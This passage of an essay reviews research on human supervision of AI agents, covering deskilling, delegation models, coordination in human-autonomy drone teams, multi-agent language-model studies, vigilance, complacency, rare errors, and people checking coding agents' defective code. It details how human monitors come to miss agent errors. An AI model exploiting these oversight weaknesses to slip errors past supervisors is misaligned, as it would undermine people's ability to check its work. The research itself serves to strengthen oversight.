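Neither Norwegian group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but most of them had gained a year or more of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. They had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much. Okumura and colleagues,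 whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, likewise saw no decline in unaided detection over three years, but ordinary learning in that time could also have masked one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the decline was temporary, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which is closer to complacency than to forgetting. Even a temporary effect matters to a supervisor if it lasts as long as the AI is in use. Like the Polish doctors, the finance manager is still using AI, and works with the agents every day.

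Neither study measured whether doctors noticed polyps that the AI had missed, which is the closest equivalent to catching an agent's error. Together, the studies make it plausible that doctors lose some of their unaided skill while AI is in regular use, but they don't show that this loss is general or permanent.

### Learning to program with AI

The evidence on beginners is stronger in one respect, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The study was done under a research programme at Anthropic, an AI company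 that sells coding tools.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant difference, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill most relevant to supervision. The group without AI may have done better on these questions because it had more practice. Its median member ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them without AI.

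How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
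| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who took the finished code and then asked how it worked scored far higher than those who only took the code, though the two groups behaved almost identically at first. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning in this task, but not that asking for explanations would prevent that loss for everybody.

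The experiment was also limited to about an hour, one library and a chat assistant, and participants had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation, but they did not test this. In their pilot studies on one recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of those told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

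Other work from 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Easier access led people to ask for help more often, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. This may partly be because weaker solvers ask for more help. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished those who used AI in place of practice from those who used it alongside practice. Both groups can produce the same work with AI even though they have learned different things, so an employer can't tell from the finished work who would be able to check it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found better performance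 with AI and flat or reduced ability without it, but that nobody has yet shown AI eroding learning at large scale. The experiments that can measure learning are small, and the large records of AI use don't show what people have learned.

### Why similar workers check so differently

Even workers who have kept some skill may decide not to use it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check. The worker chooses whichever option best balances success and effort, and laziness, fatigue and misplaced trust play no part in the choice.

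If the worker delegates, the chance of success is

*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *w*

where *a* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *f* is the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds, and *w* is the chance that the worker then gets the task right by hand. More effort raises *f*, but each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last.

In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker, and 26 units more than failure to the employer. If doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, delegating without any checks saves all of that effort but lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units, so the worker is 1.1 units better off. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort, because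 it counts 30 per cent of the worker's effort as its own, so it is 1.85 units worse off.

Whether this worker checks depends on how good they are at it. The model's measure of checking ability can be restated as the share of the AI's errors that a worker would find at full effort. In the example, workers check only if that share is above about 26 per cent. A worker who could find 23 per cent doesn't check at all, because even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth. One who could find 33 per cent puts in a little over a third of full effort and finds about 15 per cent of the errors. The success rate is then 69 per cent, still lower than by hand.

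For a faster worker, whose manual work costs only 1 unit, the change is abrupt. Below about 41 per cent, the worker does everything by hand. Just above it, the worker delegates every task and checks with about three-quarters of full effort. The worker's benefit rises or falls in direct proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either none or all. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster as delegation increased, some workers delegated only part of the work and the transition became smoother.

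In this model, a more accurate AI can make results worse. Suppose the faster worker could find only 20 per cent of the AI's errors, and an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy from 65 to 70 per cent. Before the upgrade, the effort saved by delegating would not have made up for the extra failures, so the worker did the task by hand and succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After the upgrade, the saved effort outweighs the extra failures for the worker, who delegates without checking, and success falls to 70 per cent.

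The numbers are illustrative, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have validated the model. They applied it to data from one clinician reading 38 sets of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician fully matched the experts' findings on 44.7 per cent of cases, compared with 39.5 per cent when using AI and 36.8 per cent for the AI alone. Using AI cut the clinician's time by about a third. From the model, they estimate that the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but this figure is very uncertain because the three success rates differ by only one to three cases. They also assume that workers know how accurate the AI is. When workers overestimate its accuracy, they delegate more and the employer's losses spread to more workers.

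Checking ability stays fixed in the model, but Bainbridge expected it to decline without practice. If she was right, a clerk just above the threshold could fall below it, stop checking, and so lose the practice that checking provided. Nobody has tested this combination of a threshold and declining skill. If it does occur, an employer would have a reason to keep some manual work in the clerk's week even when the agents could do all of it.

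## Communication and coordination during the work

A clerk with the skill to catch a bad payment can still miss it if a supplier's warning goes unread until after the batch has gone out. In 2013, the cognitive psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues Gorman, Myers and Duran set out the theory of interactive team cognition, which focuses on such exchanges rather than on team members' shared knowledge. Cooke's group also studies how teams adjust when something disrupts their work.

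### Three people and a drone

Much of the evidence comes from a simulator in Arizona, which Cooke, Demir and McNeese describe in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016). Three people operate one drone to photograph ground targets in 40-minute missions. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target, and the pilot flies the drone. The photographer sets the camera and needs the drone at a suitable altitude and speed. They communicate by typed chat, and none of them has enough information to do the job alone.

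At each target the best order is the same. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and the photographer negotiate speed and altitude, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. Cooke's group turns the timing of these events into a coordination score:

*K* = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Here *I* is the time of the navigator's information, *N* the time of the negotiation and *F* the time of the feedback. If they come at minutes 1, 3 and 5, the score is 4 divided by 2, or 2. A score below 1 means the negotiation began before the navigator's information arrived. The researchers mostly study how the score changes from target to target, and a higher score is not better in itself.

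One of their experiments allows a rough comparison of the two views. Twenty all-human teams flew five missions, and the researchers used Pathfinder to map each member's knowledge after the first and last missions. Neither the similarity nor the accuracy of the members' maps changed detectably, but the teams' performance improved, and observers' ratings of their exchanges rose from 1.7 out of 5 in the first mission to 3.4 in the fourth. This fits the interaction view, but the test of knowledge was weak. The members had trained and flown a mission before the first mapping, and the researchers had to discard some ratings because they had listed one term twice and left out another.

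### The synthetic pilot

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program that could act as the pilot in a three-person drone team. The program used ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and skill, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind. In every team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was the program in the mixed teams, a third participant in the novice teams, and an experimenter in the expert teams. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

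Cooke and colleagues give the figures. The first three scores in the table start at 1,000 and lose points for faults and delays.

| Average | Mixed teams | Novice teams | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

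The mixed teams' lead over the novices in mission score could be chance, so on that measure the program looks about as good as a beginner. But the mixed teams took longer to get their pictures, and their mission scores declined from the first mission to the last, while the expert teams' scores rose. The expert pilots were better at both flying and communicating, so we can't tell how much of their teams' lead came from communication alone.

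The program had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the human beginners, but it averaged 608 with two people. Some of the gap may be technical, because in four missions the program stopped responding altogether, even to messages in the right form. Still, the comparison suggests that buying an agent based on tests without people is risky. An invoice agent that works perfectly with a matching agent may do much worse when a clerk sends it half a sentence about a credit note.

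### Offering information unasked

Team researchers distinguish pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Pushing usually suggests that members have learned what the others need. As the teams gained experience, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 per mission in the novice teams and from 17.9 to 12.7 in the expert teams. In the mixed teams, the number stayed between 5 and 6. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixed teams' coordination had not matured.

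They also describe the mixed teams as pulling information (asking for it) more than pushing it (offering it). The counts don't support this very well, since the mixed teams asked fewer questions and offered fewer updates than the other teams. A later paper from the same laboratory says that mixed teams did less of both, which seems the safer description.

According to Cooke, the program requested the information it needed but did not give the others what they needed in time, and the people then stopped volunteering information too. Her group calls this entrainment, meaning one member's way of communicating changes everybody else's. If this happens in offices, a quiet agent could make the people around it quieter. Suppose a clerk attaches notes to drafts ("supplier is moving banks in June") and the payment agent never acknowledges or acts on them. The clerk may stop writing notes, and the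 manager, who also read them, would lose a source of warnings.

The experiment doesn't prove that this happened. The team totals include the pilot's own messages, so a program that sends few messages lowers them even if the people behave as before. The people also had to use template phrases when writing to the program, because it couldn't handle the full range of ordinary language, and this discourages spontaneous remarks. A better test would count only the messages between the navigator and the photographer.

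### Believing that the pilot is a machine

People may also communicate differently just because they think a teammate is a machine. In the experiment with 20 all-human teams, Cooke and colleagues told the navigators and photographers in half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. These participants liked the pilot more and found the last mission less demanding than those who knew the pilot was human. They also gave more suggestions (696 versus 511), though this difference could be due to chance.

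The two groups had similar mission scores. But when Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) analysed the teams again in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, they found that those told their pilot was synthetic had planned less and been less efficient at each target. The two results are compatible because mission score and target efficiency are different measures. It is uncertain how firmly participants believed the pilot was synthetic. When asked afterwards whether they had suspected a human, 90 per cent of those told it was synthetic said yes, although the question may have given them the idea.

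If simply believing that a teammate is an AI makes people plan less, better agents won't fully solve the problem. The finance manager might discuss month-end with a human assistant on the 25th, but not think to tell the payment agent, or the clerk who works with it, that a large refund is due.

### Planted obstacles

Researchers learn little about team situation awareness from routine missions, because a team can succeed by repeating what it has done before. They therefore introduce obstacles, called roadblocks, such as a new target mid-mission. In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) measured the share of obstacles each team overcame and recorded which members told which others what they were seeing. A team does well if the members needed to respond notice the change and act on it together, and the others can carry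 on with their work.

The expert teams' odds of overcoming an obstacle were about four times those of the novice teams and seven times those of the mixed teams. The gap between mixed and novice teams could be due to chance, but the mixed teams coordinated significantly less well around the obstacles than the all-human teams.

Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, measured how much each team rearranged its activity when conditions changed. They used entropy, which is higher when a system passes through more different arrangements in a given time. The expert teams changed their messages, their use of the controls and the drone's flight. The novice teams changed how they flew but not much about how they communicated, and they overcame few obstacles. The mixed teams were rigid in all three. The laboratory also analysed the timing of the chat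 and likewise found the mixed teams too predictable and the novice teams too erratic, with the expert teams in between.

A finance team that sends the same confirmations in the same order every afternoon may therefore look well coordinated until an unusual payment arrives. The order works for ordinary batches, but the test of coordination is whether anyone departs from it when a supplier reports a fraud at ten to four.

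In the experiment on belief, Cooke and colleagues planted failures in the chat link between two team members, but the failures went largely unnoticed. People expect delays in typed messages, so a broken link looked like a slow colleague, and the researchers had to drop the measure. A supervisor who waits for an agent's warnings has the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether a warning was lost or there was no problem to report.

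### Failures of displays, failures of the agent, and an attack

Cooke's laboratory then made things go wrong on purpose. Twenty-two teams flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart, and met three kinds of trouble:

- In an automation failure, the pilot's or the photographer's screen lost readings, and another member could supply them.
- In an agent failure, the pilot repeated a question that someone had already answered, flew on before the photographer had taken the picture, or adjusted the altitude for the wrong target.
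- A cyber-attack came in the tenth and most demanding mission.

The pilot was in fact a trained experimenter in another room, who imitated the earlier program. As the missions went on, the teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the agent failures, and they coped poorly with the attack. A plausible reason is that a blank screen is obvious, while an agent that flies on to the next target seems to be working. But the comparison is not clean, because the failures varied in severity from mission to mission and the attack coincided with the heaviest workload.

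The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by performance and counted pushed and pulled messages per minute.

| Messages per minute | No failure | Automation failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best teams, information offered | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Weakest teams, information offered | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Best teams, questions and repeated requests | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Weakest teams, questions and repeated requests | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

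The best teams responded more strongly to a failing agent than to a failing screen, while the weakest responded almost equally to both. Good teams also asked more questions when the agent failed, so the preference for pushing information rather than asking for it seems to hold mainly for routine work. The groups did not differ in the total number of chat messages. The study's design partly explains the pattern, because teams could overcome these failures only by communicating, and they were grouped partly by how many failures they overcame.

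### Where the agent was a person

Of these drone experiments, only the comparison of mixed, novice and expert teams used a real program as the pilot. In the experiment on belief, the pilot was an ordinary participant, and in the experiment on failures, a researcher played the pilot. Having a person pose as the agent lets researchers produce the same failure at the same moment in every team, but the teams then face only the failures the researchers thought to script.

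In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) ran a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a researcher controlled the robot navigator. Human and robot navigators performed equally well, but the mission commanders' brain activity suggested that working with the robot affected their social cognition. This supports the idea that a machine changes a team even when it performs as well as a person. The study doesn't show whether the commanders would have noticed the robot's mistakes.

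Some of the synthetic pilot's faults came from the technology of its time. Today's language models can read a badly spelled message without a template, but their fluency does not show whether agents built on them will give other team members what they need at the right moment.

### Experiments with language models

Newer experiments use other tasks, so they do not directly replicate the drone studies. According to United Nations University, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a field experiment in which more than 2,300 people had 40 minutes to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages, and more of the messages concerned the task. They also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and left 58 per cent of the work to their partner, compared with 50 per cent in the human pairs. More messages and fewer edits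 are an awkward combination for a supervisor, because editing a text is one way people find its errors.

The agent can also talk too much. In a July 2026 study by Nixon and colleagues, which Graffius summarises, 16 teams of two students and a language model and 17 teams of three students discussed a mountain-rescue dilemma for 18 minutes. The model talked the most and contributed the least new information, so its useful remarks may get lost among the rest. This is almost the opposite of the synthetic pilot's fault, which was saying too little. The model was small and played a fixed character, so a stronger one might do better.

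Mixed teams sometimes communicate more than all-human teams, but in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI teammate communicated less often and more briefly. The difference seems to depend on the task and the agent, so the number of messages is a poor guide to how well a mixed team is coordinating.

Language models may be more useful for getting people to share what they know. Researchers study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member holds some of the facts and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups such a task. A language model that led the discussion increased the information shared but did not significantly improve decisions, and neither did a human facilitator. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that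 in a hiring task with 138 groups of three, a language-model facilitator raised the rate of correct agreement from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent. The facilitator had seen neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why only the later one found better decisions. The later experiment does show that an agent can help people find an error that it cannot detect itself.

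### Asking again, and acting on the answer

Agents also depend on what others tell them. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks in which one agent had to collect facts from others before deciding. In some versions another agent answered about the wrong month, place or definition. In others it gave a vague answer or missed the first request. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for four of the 13 models.

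| Model | Reliable replies | Reply about the wrong thing | Vague reply | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |

Most models recovered well when a partner did not reply. Many failed when the partner sent a plausible reply that answered a different question, and in more than half of those cases GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for a correction. The top three models performed almost identically with reliable partners, so a company that tested them only with such partners would not learn which one accepts an April delivery record as proof of a May delivery.

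Agents can receive the information they need and still fail to act on it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where each urgent patient had a separate agent and the facts about a patient could be spread over several calls. When the facts were spread out, teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for a single agent that handled every patient. In 80 per cent of the teams' failures, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. In 57 per cent of the failures, the agent responsible for the booking had all the facts when it took its last action but still did not book the patient in time.

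Opus 5 teams that had only the shared notes and calendar did better than those that could also send each other messages. Clearer instructions helped much more. Every successful set of instructions included a rule against offering urgent patients something other than a same-day visit. For Claude Sonnet 5, a set that also told agents to act on information from other callers raised success to 92 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a set with a different instruction in its place. All the team members were AI agents, so the figures don't carry over to mixed teams. But they are a good reason to keep investigating a failure after finding that the agent had the information.

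### Watching the exchange as well as the output

For the finance team, this suggests that the manager should check who told whom what, and when, as well as the finished batch. The batch may be correct even if the clerk's warning reached nobody, because what the clerk warned about turned out to be harmless. The same failure to pass on a warning could let a false payment through the next day.

The coordination score from the drone task can be adapted for this. Let *I* be the time when the clerk reports a problem, *N* the time when the manager opens the batch and *F* the time of approval. The score is (*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *N*). If the clerk reports at 3.30, and the manager opens the batch at 3.50 and approves it at 4.00, the score is 3. If the report comes at 3.55, the score is 0.5, and the manager may already have passed the line in question. A report after approval gives a negative score. A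 run of low scores points to a timing problem, which more training on invoices will not fix.

The log should also show whether the message changed anything. If the clerk writes that a supplier has withdrawn an invoice, somebody can check that the payment agent retrieved the note and removed the draft. Paliskara and colleagues found that it can help to have a software check that makes an agent read its peers' messages before it commits an action, though which remedy worked depended on the setting. In the finance team, the payment system could refuse to send a batch while a note from the clerk remained unread. Because an agent may read a note without acting on it, the system should also show the manager what the agent did in response.

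A drop in messages also deserves attention. If the clerk used to attach ten notes a week and now attaches two, there may be fewer problems, or the clerk may have concluded that nobody reads the notes. The manager can ask which it is. To test the link, the manager can plant a harmless obstacle, such as a note withdrawing a dummy invoice, and check whether the draft is gone by four o'clock.

None of the experiments tested whether supervisors who follow the exchange catch more errors than those who look only at the output. Following it takes time, and a manager who tried to read every message between three agents would have little time left for the payments. It makes more sense to check the few exchanges on which a costly action depends, such as a change of bank account, including phone calls and in-person remarks that are not logged.

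## Why supervisors of reliable agents miss errors

Even when every message arrives on time, the manager can look straight at a false account number and approve the payment. People who supervise machines that are usually right miss errors for at least four reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all have the same result.

| Cause | What changes in the supervisor | How it might look in the finance team |
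|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Attention falls as the time spent watching grows | The manager catches an error early in a long session and misses a similar one at the end |
| Automation complacency | Checking gives way to other work because the machine has usually been right | The manager answers e-mails while scrolling through the batch |
| Rarity of errors | The supervisor wants stronger evidence before calling anything an error | The manager sees an odd account number and decides it is probably fine |
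| Being out of the loop | The supervisor no longer knows how the work reached its present state | The manager reads a warning but can't tell which payments it affects |

People may also check less because they expect a colleague to check, but that is a matter of shared responsibility.

### Time on watch

In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Trust in a machine can't explain it, because no machine was doing the participants' job. Psychologists still disagree about whether sustained attention wears out or drifts away because so little happens.

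The vigilance decrement applies best to someone watching an agent work live. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The finance manager's batch also stays on the screen, so a moment's inattention does less harm because the manager can go back to line 140. Someone watching an agent click through a bank's website can't see a step again unless the system recorded it.

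### Steady success

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency, which tested 40 people in a simulated cockpit over four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

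*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, describes the method in detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between those two levels. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

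The two groups did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, people with the constant automation caught significantly fewer of its failures. After the fourth block, those with the alternating automation caught more than 80 per cent, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

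In the 1993 study, people whose only task was monitoring the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Since the failures were easy to see, people who missed them while doing other tasks had probably shifted their attention to those tasks. The finance manager, who has e-mails to answer and a budget to finish, is in much the same position.

Complacency did not depend on how many malfunctions the automation caught. People whose system caught 9 in 16 were about as complacent as those whose system caught 14. The researchers suggested that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine's behaviour never changes. If so, a steady agent is a greater hazard than an erratic one that makes the same number of errors. But even the better system missed one malfunction in eight, which would be a poor record for an invoice agent. The experiment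 did not test automation that was right 99 per cent of the time.

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Rare errors

Even a supervisor who is fresh, undistracted and new to the machine can miss an error because errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when 50 per cent did. Untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of cases or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists,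 airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and calls it particularly stubborn.

Researchers explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell errors from correct work (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before reporting an error (the criterion, or threshold). Let *H* be the share of real errors that a person reports and *F* the share of correct items that the person wrongly reports. Then

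sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose four payments in a batch of 200 are false. A manager who queries 84 per cent of false payments and 16 per cent of genuine ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. This manager catches three or four of the false payments and makes about 31 needless phone calls. If the threshold rises to 1 and sensitivity stays at 2, the manager catches only two false payments but makes just four or five needless calls. The manager can still tell false payments from genuine ones equally well, and makes fewer mistakes in total. But the company is worse off, because it loses far more from a false payment than from a phone call.

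*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared searches where 1 to 30 per cent of cases had a target with searches where about half did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly differed (0.13, which could be chance), and the shift in threshold was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, so 1.8 may be too high.

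Feedback increased people's reluctance to report a target, which grew more in experiments that told them after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that nothing was there. A manager who hears after every batch that all was well might become more reluctant to query payments for the same reason, even if that means only that no supplier has complained yet.

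*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. In its experiment, 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10 per cent of displays for some participants and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. Participants missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses this was mainly explained by mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity probably has some direct effect. They gave participants no feedback, which may partly explain why mind wandering seemed to matter so much, since Caruso and colleagues found smaller threshold shifts without feedback.

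### Out of the loop

A person can also watch an automated system attentively and still lose track of the situation. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people perform a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and varied how much of the decision it took over. When the program failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide for themselves. People lost less of their understanding when they had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving the result.

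A manager who could easily have prepared the batch by hand may not understand it when opening it at ten to four, because the agents made 200 small decisions that the manager didn't follow. If the matching agent then reports that an order file was out of date, the manager has ten minutes to work out which payments depended on it. Unlike the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, this problem can arise without months away from practice.

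Records of known errors could help a company tell the causes apart. If misses increase towards the end of long sessions, the vigilance decrement is a likely cause. If they occur mainly when the manager has other work open, complacency is more likely. A rise in misses together with a fall in needless queries suggests that the manager has a higher threshold for querying the work. If the manager suspects an error promptly but corrects it slowly or wrongly, they may no longer understand how the work was done. The signs can overlap, since the rarity of errors may cause a bored manager's mind to wander late in the day. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because shortening sessions won't help the manager understand how a batch was produced.

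### When a better agent gets a worse supervisor

If an agent makes fewer errors and its supervisor catches a smaller share of them, the total can go either way. The number of errors that escape is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the agent's error rate and *d* the detection rate, the share of errors that the supervisor finds and corrects. The following figures are invented.

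| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (*N*) | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate (*e*) | 4% | 1% |
| Errors made | 8 | 2 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Errors that escape | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a given error escapes | 20% | 60% |

Each of the better agent's errors is three times as likely to get through, but a quarter fewer errors get through in total. A company that cares only about the number of bad payments should prefer the better agent, even with the less watchful manager.

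The harm from inattention is also limited. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of errors misses 20 per cent, so the share missed can grow at most fivefold, to 100 per cent. If a new agent makes fewer than a fifth as many errors as the old one, fewer will escape even if that supervisor stops looking altogether. In the baggage search, too, targets became 50 times rarer while people became only four times as likely to miss one, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags fell by 92 per cent.

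The lower detection rate matters in at least three situations. One is when the workload grows, since a company that trusts the better agent will probably give it more work. If that agent produces 400 outputs instead of 200, 2.4 errors go undetected, more than with the weaker agent at 200. The two are equal when the better agent produces about 267 outputs.

Another is a sudden change in the agent. Suppose an update pushes the error rate back up to 4 per cent while the manager, who hasn't noticed, still catches only 40 per cent of errors. The manager then misses 4.8 errors in each batch of 200, three times as many as when the company had a weaker agent and a watchful manager. The manager's detection rate may recover as errors become common again, but in the cockpit experiment the constant group did not fully recover even after the automation failed completely.

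The total also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose two of the weaker agent's eight errors were payments on forged invoices, and the better agent avoids only the other six, which were small misreadings. The manager used to miss 20 per cent of the forgeries and now misses 60 per cent. The company makes fewer bad payments overall, but the number of forged invoices it pays rises from 0.4 to 1.2 per batch, so it loses more money to fraud.

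The research on rarity suggests that detection will fall as an agent improves, but in the cockpit experiment the level of reliability made no clear difference. A company therefore has to measure *d* for its own supervisors. Their confidence is not a substitute, because two recent studies of people checking AI agents show that such confidence can be misleading.

### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. Others did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

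The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote a program for each task, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it with any input or question the agent before handing it in. In each round, one of the agent's programs was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. Each program had to pass a set of automatic checks, and the programs with silent defects did pass. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

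In one task, the agent's program had to add up a gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the task's example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect fixed it. In another task, the program correctly merged overlapping classes but also wrongly merged classes that merely followed one another. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect.

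Overall, participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second (see table).

| Tasks with a silent defect in which the participant ... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
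| fixed it | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants missed more errors at this point than at any other, before they had any evidence to notice or misread. In the five steps of supervision, this is a failure to know what to expect. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it.

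Participants checked better in the second round, though no more often. The feedback between rounds may have helped, since one participant said it made them suspect a trap. Practice could have had the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two.

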